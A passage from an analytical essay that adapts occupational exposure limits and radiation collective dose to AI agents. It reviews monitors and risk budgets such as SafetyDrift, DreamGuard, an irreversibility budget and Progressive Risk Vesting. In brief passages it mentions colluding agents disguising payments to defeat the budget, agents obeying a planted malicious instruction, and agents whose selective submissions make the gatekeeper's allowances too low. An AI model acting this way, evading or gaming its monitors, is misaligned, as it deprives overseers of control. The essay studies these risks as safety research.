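This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. The first two entries can never go down, because an agent can't undo having read a password. Twelve rules assign each state to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading sensitive data puts the agent at the mild level. If it also uses the network irreversibly, it moves to the violated level.

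The two maximums don't record whether the agent read or sent first, so only the third entry can reflect the order. In the update formula, that entry describes only the latest action. If an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, the latest action is irreversible and the level is violated. If it sends the email first, the latest action is a reversible read and the level is only critical. In the paper's text, however, the third entry covers all of the agent's actions so far. Both orders would then count as violations, and SafetyDrift would fail to distinguish the two runs that motivate it.

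#### From states to probabilities

SafetyDrift treats the five levels as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. Violated is an absorbing state, meaning that the agent can never leave it. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 2,375 observed transitions:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
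| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent at mild can reach a violation within two steps in three main ways. It can go there directly, stay at mild for one step first, or pass through elevated:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Repeating the calculation for five steps gives about 46% from mild but about 30% from critical, so the lower level appears more dangerous. This happens because the table mixes different kinds of task, and many of the runs at mild come from tasks where almost every run ends in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore estimated a separate chain for each type of task.

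They had designed 40 tasks, ten of each type, and ran each one 5 to 10 times with a Claude Sonnet model in a simulated environment. This produced 357 runs:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
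| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

A developer who used one threshold for all tasks would therefore either interrupt system administrators constantly or miss most leaks in communication tasks.

#### How well the prediction works

Dhodapkar and Pishori turned these chains into a monitor. It looks up the agent's level and type of task and intervenes if the chance of a violation is too high. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs. Showing the language model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

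The type of task explains most of these results, so they are weaker evidence for tracking states than they appear. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor performed almost exactly as well. The judge had no information about how often each type of task had gone wrong, so its poor results don't show that it needed information about the agent's state.

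The labels are also coarse. SafetyDrift's classifier can detect that an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending a summary would still count as having leaked data. This may be why all 100 communication runs count as violations, since many such tasks require the agent to read something and then send a message. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this could inflate the violation rate.

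Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a safety violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows because their chain has no state for finishing a task and no way to return to a lower level. In the experiments, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. In Bouke's model, described earlier, a run can also end because the agent finishes. If an agent had a 1% chance of a violation and a 12% chance of finishing at each step, its chance of ever committing a violation would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.12), or 7.7%, instead of 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori agree that the probability over the expected length of a task is more relevant.

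The current level may not contain all the history that matters. A chain that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that only the current level matters. A monitor that also used the previous level did no better at catching violations, but extra history would have added little if the monitor's performance depended mostly on the type of task.

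Almost all of the evidence comes from one model. Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran 19 tests with the smaller Claude Haiku and found similar violation rates. This is encouraging, but there were too few tests to show that other models behave the same way.

### When should an agent's exposure fade?

In SafetyDrift, exposure to sensitive data never fades. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, take nearly the opposite approach in a monitor that checks each action before an agent carries it out. DreamGuard uses a small neural network to maintain a summary of the run so far. From this summary it calculates how likely the proposed action is to be hazardous in itself, and how much the run appears to be building towards a hazard. It smooths the second score, p, with a fading average:

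A_new = β × A_old + (1 − β) × p

This is the one-compartment model again, with an added factor of 1 − β that keeps the result on the same scale as p. Each step counts as a fixed period of clearance. Lin and colleagues tried values of β from 0.35 to 0.80, which correspond to half-lives of about 0.7 to 3.1 steps. Even at β = 0.80, only about 11% of a warning remains after ten steps.

Lin and colleagues also give an example of a score that fell too soon. An agent had to update software with a known security flaw. DreamGuard's combined risk score was 0.341 when the agent opened the security report, then fell to 0.005 as the agent searched through files for several steps. When the agent tried to contact an outside website, the score jumped to 0.921 and DreamGuard stopped the agent. The score was near zero before that last step, although Lin and colleagues present this as a case of risk accumulating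 over a long run. DreamGuard reacted to the outside request when it came and gave no earlier warning.

The example also has the labelling problem described above. DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift's data, where contacting the network after reading a sensitive file is labelled a hazard. But the website in this example was the public index of Python software, an ordinary place to look for an update.

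This run wasn't typical. On SafetyDrift's tasks, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. The simple rule based on task type would produce more false alarms, although Lin and colleagues used a different split of the data. In a separate live test with 100 cases, agents behaved safely in 73% of the unsafe cases with DreamGuard and 19% without any monitor. They completed 90% of the harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 94% without a monitor.

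In DreamGuard, the summary of the run seems to matter more than the fading average. On a benchmark of security risks, removing the summary raised the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 73.7%. Removing the fading average, together with a second average over the last few steps, reduced the share of unsafe runs caught from 77.2% to 70.1% and raised false alarms only slightly.

A fading average is reasonable for suspicion. If an agent does something odd and then works normally for 50 steps, the odd step was probably innocent. But a password that the agent read 50 steps ago may still be in its context, and it is just as easy to leak as it was at the start. Time alone doesn't clear most of an agent's exposures. Some event has to end them:

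| Exposure | What ends it |
|---|---|
| A permission the agent doesn't need | Someone revokes it |
| Private text in the agent's context | Someone removes the text, along with any notes the agent made from it |
| A private folder the agent made public | Someone closes the folder, though other people may have copied the files |
| A leaked password | Someone changes the password |
| A leaked medical record | Nothing |

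SafetyDrift handles the last row correctly but not the second. If a developer wipes an agent's context and notes after it reads a customer's file, the agent can no longer leak what was in them, but SafetyDrift would still treat the agent as exposed. An agent that runs for months would eventually read something sensitive, after which the monitor would treat every routine email as a likely leak. A better measure would record each exposure separately and remove it only after the event that ends it. For the leaked medical record, the measure would have to distinguish the agent's exposure, which a developer can end, from the patient's, which continues.

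### Hazard rates that depend on history

People who favour hazard rates have a good reply to all of these examples. Each hazard rate is conditional on the earlier steps, so it can already take account of order. Suppose reading the file is harmless in itself, and an email has a 2% chance of leaking private data if the agent has already read the file but only a 0.01% chance if it hasn't:

| | Hazard rate of reading | Hazard rate of sending | Sum |
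|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then send | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Send, then read | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The sum differs between the two runs. The same method works for a worker whose risk at 2 µg/m³ depends on whether an earlier leak sensitised them, and for a smoker whose risk from asbestos is higher than a non-smoker's. Addition fails only when each kind of step has a fixed weight, whatever came before it. If an agent's runs are split evenly between the two orders, the best fixed weight for sending an email is about 0.01, which is half the true risk in the first case and 100 times the true risk in the second.

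So the fourth view is right about exposure scores with fixed weights but wrong if it claims that no sum can work. In principle, it is a way of estimating the third view's hazard rates. SafetyDrift's chain already supplies a rough version of them. Its chance of a violation at the next step is 0.13 from mild and 0.07 from elevated, so a run that spends two steps at mild and one at elevated has a cumulative hazard of 0.33. The corresponding probability of a violation is

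1 − 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.93 = 30%

The drawback is that somebody has to model the history. If an agent can take ten kinds of action, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and a developer will never see most of them. The model therefore has to reduce the history to a few facts, such as the three in SafetyDrift. Even SafetyDrift's 60 states allow up to 3,600 transitions, more than the 2,375 observed transitions that Dhodapkar and Pishori had for estimating the probabilities. Many of these are impossible because two of the entries in each state never go down, but the data would still be thin for the rest. This is why the main analysis uses five levels.

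Leaving out an important fact can make the rates wrong for nearly every run, even if they are right on average. The 30% above does not account for the type of task, so it is probably far too high for an agent debugging code and too low for one handling correspondence. The developer might not notice from the overall results, since the errors would largely cancel out.

A rule about sequences can avoid the need to estimate rates, for example by requiring a person's approval for any outside email after the agent has read private data. This rule needs no calibration because it depends only on whether the agent has read private data, which the log can show with certainty. But it treats a careful summary and a raw copy of the customer database alike, so the approver would have to read every email. An agent that handles correspondence might need approval in almost every run. The log also has to cover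 every agent involved, because if one agent reads the file and passes the contents to another that sends the email, neither agent's own history contains both steps.

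## Adding exposure across many agents

A company that runs a thousand agents can keep each one within its exposure limit and still face a large total risk. Whether the agents' exposures can be added into one figure depends partly on who or what is exposed. If all thousand agents have write access to the same customer database, the sum is the exposure of that database, like one worker's exposure from several machines. If each agent has access to a different customer's records, the sum combines the exposures of a thousand customers. Radiation protection has a measure for totals of this second kind, and firm advice against misusing it.

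### Collective dose

Collective dose is the sum of the radiation doses received by everyone in a group. Its unit is the person-sievert:

S = E₁N₁ + E₂N₂ + ...

Each E is the average dose in a subgroup, and each N is the number of people in it. A hundred workers who receive 10 millisieverts (mSv) each have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and so do 100,000 people who receive 0.01 mSv each. Treating the two groups as equivalent assumes the linear no-threshold model.

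According to *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), collective dose is for comparing ways of protecting people, mainly at work. The commission (ICRP) is advisory, but most countries base their radiation rules on its recommendations. Suppose a repair exposes either two workers to 20 mSv each or ten workers to 3 mSv each. The collective doses are 40 and 30 person-millisieverts, so the second plan is better by this measure, and no one receives a high dose.

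The ICRP warns against using collective dose to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Estimates for the Chernobyl accident show what is at stake. In 2006, Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, set their prediction for the whole continent beside an earlier one for the most exposed groups:

| | Most exposed groups | Europe |
|---|---|---|
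| People | 600,000 | 570 million |
| Average dose | 66 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Collective dose | about 40,000 person-sieverts | 285,000 person-sieverts |
| Predicted cancer deaths | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of the population's cancer deaths | 3.5% | 0.01% |

Over the 20 years in which the average European received that 0.5 mSv, natural sources added about 20 mSv. Cardis and colleagues give a range of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths for Europe, but they say the unknown shape of the dose-response curve at very low doses adds further uncertainty. They also think national cancer statistics are unlikely ever to reveal the effect, so the prediction probably can't be checked.

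The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath* defends the calculation. It describes a 2016 report that multiplied 400,000 person-sieverts by a 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, and calls this a valid and routine use of the linear model. The multiplication does follow from the model, but the accuracy of the result depends on the risk per sievert. With the ICRP's figure of about 5%, the answer would be 20,000 deaths. If small doses are harmless, most of the predicted deaths would not occur.

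The ICRP's later guidance allows predictions in some cases. In *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) say that predictions may help in deciding, for example, whether a population needs medical follow-up. But they consider predictions "more misleading than informative" for tiny doses to huge populations.

A developer could use total capability-steps in the same way, to compare two permission systems that do the same work. It would be much riskier to predict the harm from a million lightly exposed agents by multiplying their total by the harm per capability-step measured in a few heavily over-privileged ones. But the developer would have a better chance of checking that prediction than cancer researchers have of checking theirs, because a log entry often identifies the agent that deleted a file, whereas a tumour doesn't show whether radiation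 caused it.

Some of the ICRP's advice on reporting also applies to agents. When individual doses differ by several orders of magnitude, the ICRP recommends splitting the group into dose ranges and giving the number of people, the average dose and the uncertainty for each. A fleet total should likewise not combine three agents that have administrator access with thousands that can only read a calendar. The ICRP also notes that if the expected number of cases is below one, the most likely number is zero. At a risk of 5% per sievert, this applies to any collective dose under 20 person-sieverts.

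### How likely is at least one harmful run?

Probabilities of harm avoid the need for a dose-response curve, but they don't simply add up across agents either. Let F be the probability that one agent does harm during its run, which its hazard rates determine. For N such agents, Bouke gives the range

F ≤ P(at least one does harm) ≤ min(1, N × F)

With F = 0.01 and N = 100, the probability can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. It is 0.01 if the agents only ever do harm together, perhaps because they share a fault. It is 1 if no two of them ever do harm on the same occasion, so that the separate 1% chances fill every possibility. If the agents are independent, it is

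1 − (1 − F)^N = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Bouke warns that agents may not be independent even if they never communicate, because they can share a model, a task or an environment.

The expected number of harmful runs is N × F = 1 in all three cases, since expected values add even when the agents are correlated. The chance of a very bad day is another matter:

| How the harms are related | At least one harmful run | Expected number | Ten or more harmful runs |
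|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| They are independent | 63% | 1 | about 1 in 13 million |
| They always coincide | 1% | 1 | 1% |

Correlation therefore lowers the chance of at least one harmful run but raises the chance of many at once. If each harmful run costs $10,000, the company's expected loss is $10,000 in every case, but only in the last case does it have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large company might not mind the difference, but a loss of that size could bankrupt a small one.

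A fleet can also carry more risk than a single agent that makes the same total number of attempts. In the earlier example, an agent has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of going out of scope at each attempt. Ten independent agents with ten attempts each have a 62% chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. A single agent with 100 attempts has a 43% chance, because it stops taking risks once it finishes its task, whereas in the fleet the other nine agents continue after one finishes. If the agents share what they learn, neither figure may be right. Bouke suggests testing this by comparing agents that share their findings with agents that don't, using the same total number of attempts.

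### A shared budget for irreversible actions

Companies usually check agents' actions one at a time. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes a risk budget for the whole fleet instead. Software that the agents can't alter assigns a risk score to each action that is hard to undo and adds it to a running total. If the next action would take the total over the budget, the software blocks it or refers it to a person.

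The price is the 95th percentile of the residual loss, which is the loss the company can't recover through measures such as refunds and cancellations. The residual loss should be below the price 19 times out of 20.

Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept a total residual loss of up to $250,000 in a trading day. For 5% of the day, a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to place an order. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the residual loss is 52% of the order's value.

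A $20,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $5,000 and a price of $10,400. A budget of $250,000 covers 24 such orders, with a total expected loss of $120,000, or 0.48 times the limit. The simulation gave nearly the same result:

| Agents | Loss with separate checks on each order | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | about 0.48 times the limit |
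| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | about 0.48 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | about 0.48 times the limit |

The 48-fold overrun is less surprising given that Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 while the number of agents and the loss both grew 20-fold. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss than one with 50. Still, the simulation shows that capping each order does not limit the total.

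Stopping the fleet in response to observed losses worked less well. With a circuit breaker that shut everything down when observed losses reached the limit, total losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if loss data arrived instantly and 2.2 times the limit if the data was delayed by the length of a burst. With that delay, the circuit breaker had the same weakness as a factory that waits for the first cases of illness before acting.

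However, the shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the burst, after letting through all the routine orders before the alert. Once the agents had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait until the next refill. Doubling the budget allowed more orders but led to losses over the limit in up to 33% of runs.

#### When the prices are wrong

The budget controls the total of the prices, so it controls losses only if the prices are right. Mohammadi tested several ways in which they could be wrong:

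| Problem | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Every price is half what it should be | 32% |
| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Colluding agents pass off final payments as refundable | 77% |

The second problem is that a single event can affect every order. If all the agents rush to buy from one supplier and the supplier then refuses refunds, a $20,000 order loses $15,000 on average but is still priced at $10,400. If the agents placed all 24 orders during the alert, the expected loss would be $360,000, but the running total would still be under $250,000. Raising the prices when the alert begins would help only if the software reacted almost at once. When it took a tenth of the burst to react, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and when it took a fifth, the higher prices made no difference.

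Prices that are too high are easier for a company to notice. At four times the correct price, agents carried out only 5% of the business they proposed. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side.

Pricing actions by a percentile of their losses also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so the agent would be charged nothing for it. Two independent actions like this have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so the 95th percentile of their combined loss is $100,000, even though their prices add up to zero. Mohammadi acknowledges this flaw and mentions expected shortfall as an alternative. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. It would price each action at $80,000, and the two prices together would more than cover the combined figure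 of about $103,000. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a company's only database, the 95th percentile loss would leave out that risk, while expected shortfall would include it.

All the results come from a simulation, and Mohammadi calculated the correct prices from the same distribution that generated the losses. A real company would have to estimate those prices.

Mohammadi looked for correlated behaviour in 38,452 published runs from two agent benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same type of external action. This supports the idea that one event can set off many agents. But the types were broad, such as "send" or "update", so some agents may have taken that type of action as part of their ordinary task. The runs also do not show whether losses become harder to recover when many agents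 act together, which is the problem that made the budget fail in the simulation.

### Agents that create other agents

The size of a fleet may not be fixed in advance. An agent repairing a faulty web service might create one agent to diagnose the fault and another to write a patch, and each of those might create more. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, a risk budget for such a family of agents.

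New agents start in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from doing the harm in question. They can read a copy of the code and test patches there without using any of the budget. If an agent needs to do something irreversible, such as deploying a patch, it has to ask a gatekeeper program. The gatekeeper sets an allowance, a, which has to be at least as high as the probability that the action causes harm, given everything that has happened so far. It subtracts the allowance from the budget, δ, and refuses any request that the remaining budget can't cover. Then

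a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... ≤ δ, so P(any harm) ≤ δ

The proof adds up conditional probabilities, much like the bound on an agent's cumulative hazard, and the actions don't have to be independent. With a budget of 5% and an allowance of 1% per action, the gatekeeper can approve five actions. The bound limits the chance of harm but not how much harm occurs. If the gatekeeper approves five deployments at once and they rely on the same faulty tool, all five may fail together.

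A main agent can explore more options when giving an agent authority counts against the budget but creating one does not. In a synthetic experiment by Wang, the main agent creates several candidates and lets only the one that looks best act. If each new candidate used up one percentage point of a 5% budget, the main agent could create at most five. If only the chosen candidate did, the best number to create was 14, and the average value of the result, after subtracting computing costs, rose by 5.75%.

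The guarantee depends on the allowances being high enough, and Wang doesn't provide a way to estimate them. An estimate that is right on average can be too low for the actions agents choose to submit. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing harm, so the average risk is 1%. If the allowance is set at 1%, but agents handle the harmless actions in the sandbox and send only the rest to the gatekeeper, every action it approves has twice the risk its allowance covers.

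#### The critical point

Wang also worked out how risk grows if no budget stops it. Suppose each agent with authority creates m new agents on average, and each of these receives authority with probability s. The average number of new agents with authority is then

R = m × s

Let p be the probability that any one agent with authority causes harm, independently of the rest. The table gives the chance of harm anywhere in the family when the number of new agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts:

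| | R = 0.6 | R = 1 | R = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5% | 1.23% | 9.68% | 51.86% |
| p = 0.001% | 0.0025% | about 0.45% | 51.10% |

When R is below 1, families of agents with authority tend to die out, and their average size is 1/(1 − R). For R = 0.6, the average is 2.5 agents, and the chance that a family causes harm is about 2.5 times p. Reducing each agent's chance of causing harm by a factor of 500 therefore reduces the family's chance by about the same factor.

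At R = 1, the critical point, the chance of harm is proportional to the square root of p, so the same improvement reduces it only about 22-fold. Above 1, the improvement barely reduces the chance of harm. A family with R = 1.4 has a 51.1% chance of growing forever, and if it does, some agent will eventually cause harm no matter how small p is.

If each agent creates three others on average, the system stays below the critical point as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority, regardless of the total number of agents.

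This part of Wang's paper is pure theory, and no real family of agents grows forever. If a company allows at most 1,000 agents with authority and p is 0.001%, the chance of harm can't exceed 1,000 × 0.001% = 1%, even if R is 1.4. Real agents may also fail together, although the model assumes they fail independently. If there is a 0.5% chance that they all share a defect that is certain to cause harm, the family's risk can't fall below 0.5%, no matter how few agents receive authority or how safe each one is otherwise.

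## How exposure limits are set, and whether agents could have one

The shared budget for purchasing agents assumed that the company would accept a loss of $250,000 a day, and the budget for families of agents assumed that a 5% chance of harm was tolerable. Neither came with a method for choosing that number, but hygienists have one. They decide which harm to prevent, find a dose that causes little or none of it, divide that dose by a safety margin and adjust the result to a working day.

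### From a harmless dose to a limit

An exposure limit is set to prevent a particular harm, which toxicologists call the critical effect. This is normally the harm that appears at the lowest dose, since a limit that prevents it should prevent the others too. Toxicologists derive the limit from a starting dose called the point of departure. Traditionally this is the no-effect level, the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm.

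Paustenbach and colleagues work through an example for 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a solvent that can damage the liver. They suppose that rats breathed it for two years without harm at 1,000 ppm, and mice at 1,500 ppm. The calculation uses the lower figure and divides it by 5, in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 4, in case some people are more sensitive than others:

1,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = 50 ppm

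These divisors are called uncertainty factors. Paustenbach and colleagues allow 5 to 10 for the first and 3 to 10 for the second, so the same experiment could support a limit anywhere from 10 to 67 ppm. In the example, workers had also spent their careers at 100 ppm without ill effects, which gives some reassurance about the 50 ppm limit.

For the general public, the usual total uncertainty factor is 10 × 10 = 100, according to *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty*. Limits for workers often use a smaller factor, because workers are adults, healthier than average and exposed for only about 40 hours a week.

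Real cases are messier. Dotson, Lotter and colleagues (2020), in *Setting occupational exposure limits for antimicrobial agents*, derived a limit for a disinfectant that had none. They tried three points of departure:

| Point of departure | Equivalent concentration in air | Total uncertainty factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect dose in dogs that ate the main ingredient | 23.75 mg/m³ | 180 | 0.1 mg/m³ |
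| Concentration that killed 1 rat in 10 | 65 mg/m³ | 100 | 0.7 mg/m³ |
| Lowest dose that made mice ill in a fertility study | 420 mg/m³ | 790 | 0.5 mg/m³ |

The second row adjusts for a working day. The rats breathed 131 mg/m³ of the ingredient for four hours, and Dotson and colleagues halved that concentration for an eight-hour shift, in line with Haber's rule. They intended this row to protect against irritation, but none of its uncertainty factors covers the difference between a lethal concentration and one that irritates the eyes. This omission didn't affect the result, because they chose the lowest of the three limits.

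Uncertainty factors cause much of the disagreement between limits. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compared the limits of three expert groups and found that the groups relied on nearly the same studies and mostly interpreted them the same way. Their limits differed substantially because they applied different uncertainty factors. For diacetyl, a butter flavouring that can damage the lungs, proposed limits have ranged from 1 to 200 parts per billion, a spread that *Impacts of risk assessment data, assumptions, and methods* calls "not atypical".

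### No-effect levels and benchmark doses

A no-effect level depends heavily on the size of the study. If none of ten animals is harmed at some dose, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is still 26%. A small study can therefore miss harm and produce a higher no-effect level than a larger one. Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (2022) add in *An interdisciplinary framework for derivation of occupational exposure limits* that the no-effect level has to be one of the doses tested, so it can fall far below the true threshold when those doses are widely spaced.

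Many toxicologists now prefer a benchmark dose. They fit dose-response curves to all the results and find the dose at which a chosen share of animals, commonly 5% or 10%, would be harmed. To allow for sampling error, they usually derive the limit from the lower end of that dose's confidence interval.

A benchmark dose avoids relying on the low-dose part of the curve, where the data are least informative. The four curves compared earlier disagree widely at low doses, but their estimates of the dose that harms 10% range only from 17 to 67. The uncertainty factors still have to cover the gap between a 10% rate of harm and an acceptable one. Maurer and colleagues also point out that a study with only two dose groups can't support a fitted curve.

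### Choosing a risk for carcinogens

If a substance has no threshold, no dose is entirely harmless, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the United States, a dispute over benzene shaped how that decision is made. OSHA cut its benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1978. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not shown that the old one left a significant risk.

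According to the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly could not be considered significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The opinion left OSHA to decide exactly where a risk becomes significant, and OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987 along with estimates of the risk.

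Paustenbach and colleagues say OSHA based its later limits for carcinogens partly on a risk of about 1 in 1,000, similar to the risk from workplace dangers such as falls and electrocution. NIOSH aims for 1 in 10,000 over a 45-year working life. Suppose that 45 years at 1 ppm of a substance causes 20 extra cancers per 1,000 workers, and that the risk is proportional to the concentration. The limit would then be 0.05 ppm for a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 0.005 ppm for 1 in 10,000.

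OSHA's 2016 rule on silica also assumes 45 years of exposure. It limits the eight-hour average to 0.05 mg/m³, so a worker exposed at the limit for all 45 years would have a cumulative exposure of 2.25 mg/m³-years. OSHA estimated that the risk of death at this limit was well above 1 in 1,000, but it did not consider a lower limit feasible across the affected industries.

For someone who works 250 shifts a year for 45 years, a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 11 million per shift. An AI agent might complete 11 million runs in a year, so a risk that seems negligible per run may not be negligible for the company that deploys it.

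### Feasibility and industry influence

OSHA has to consider whether employers can meet a limit, whereas the threshold limit values (TLVs) published by the association of hygienists are supposed to depend on health alone. *Assessing the direct occupational and public health impacts of solar radiation management* gives this difference as the reason OSHA's limits protect workers less than TLVs do.

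In 1988, Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem disputed that TLVs were independent. They reported that unpublished communications from companies had played an important part in setting the TLVs for 104 substances, and that company representatives had led the work on some chemicals their own employers made.

Paustenbach and colleagues defend the TLVs but concede some of the facts behind such criticism. The committee relied heavily on consulting members who worked in industry, and its documentation rarely stated the uncertainty factors. Protecting the most sensitive workers was also considered infeasible, so the TLVs are meant to protect "nearly all" workers.

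Their defence is that the limits worked. Industry's hygienists could report whether workers felt irritation at a given concentration, which few outsiders could know. Having a target led major companies to reduce exposures, and Paustenbach and colleagues say there is little doubt that millions of people avoided serious harm. This is a good argument for having limits, but it doesn't show that they were low enough, since even a lax limit can be better than none.

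Companies have tried to influence legal limits too. *Selected science* describes a coordinated industry campaign against OSHA's plan to reduce exposure to hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. Guidance on setting limits can also come from interested parties. Maurer and colleagues work for ExxonMobil, which sets internal limits for its workers, and most of Dotson's co-authors worked for a consultancy. Limits for AI agents would raise the same concern, because developers hold most of the logs needed to set them.

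### The same steps for an agent

A developer who wanted to limit idle permissions could follow the hygienist's procedure:

| Step | For a solvent | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical effect | Liver damage | A leak of customer data |
| Point of departure | Concentration that harms 10% of rats | Capability-steps at which 10% of test runs leak data |
| Uncertainty factors | From rats to people, and between people | From tests to real work, and between tasks |
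| Adjustment for time | Eight-hour shift | One run, or one day of runs |

Suppose 10% of test runs leak data at 120 capability-steps. Dividing 120 by a factor of 10 for the difference between tests and real work, and by a factor of 3 for differences between tasks, would give a limit of 4 capability-steps per run.

I chose these factors for illustration, and nobody has the evidence to choose them properly.

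Estimating uncertainty factors for agents would require leak rates for many agents, both in tests and in use. Toxicologists have only somewhat better evidence for theirs. A review cited in the hydrogen sulphide paper found that none of the studies it examined gave adequate scientific support for their uncertainty factors, although practice is improving.

The limit might not be strict enough either. If the leak rate is proportional to the dose, dividing the dose by 30 reduces the leak rate from 10% to 0.33%, which is still about 3,300 leaks in a million runs. The approach used for carcinogens, which starts from an acceptable risk, suits agents better.

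### The largest number of attempts

Bouke derives a limit of this kind for the number of attempts an agent may make. As in the earlier formula for competing endings, e is the probability of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt. The total probability that the run ends at that attempt, previously r, is now h. If both are constant, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts stays within a tolerated level ε when

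(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K] ≤ ε

Rearranging gives

(1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − εh/e

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − h). This is a negative number, so the inequality reverses:

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h)

K has to be a whole number, so the largest budget is

K = ⌊ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ε is at least e/h, the risk never exceeds the tolerated level and no cap is needed.

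With e = 0.001, h = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.98) = 11.05, so the agent may make 11 attempts. The answer is very sensitive to e:

| Out-of-scope effects per attempt (e) | Largest budget |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3 attempts |
| 0.001 | 11 attempts |
| 0.00033 (a third of 0.001) | 45 attempts |
| 0.0002 or less | No cap needed |

If a developer sets the budget at 11 attempts and e is actually 0.003, the risk is 3% instead of 1%. An error of this size is easy to make. Five out-of-scope effects in 5,000 attempts give an estimate of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.0003 to 0.0023, which corresponds to budgets of 47 down to 4 attempts. A cautious developer would choose 4, much as a toxicologist starts from the lower end of the interval for a benchmark dose.

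The budget also depends on how readily the agent finishes or stops. If h were 0.1 instead of 0.02, e/h would be exactly 1% and the agent would need no cap. Teaching an agent to give up on impossible tasks could therefore reduce risk as much as a strict budget.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes a legal limit on the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. Regulators can count these actions even though they can't observe everything an agent might affect. Existing rules are often based on how much computation went into training a model, which Osogami argues misses agents whose abilities come mainly from reasoning while they work.

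The simplest limit would let an agent take up to T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent can take, the proposed limit and how actions are counted, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world and leave out internal steps such as reasoning.

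Hygienists set a limit well below the dose they have found to be harmless, whereas Osogami would allow one action more than the evidence covers. Osogami's safety margin therefore has to come from the stricter standard for the shorter sequences. Meeting that standard could be slow. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 at each length, every extension would need about 30,000 runs without an incident, and going from 10 actions to 100 one at a time would take 2.7 million runs. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, for which a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high.

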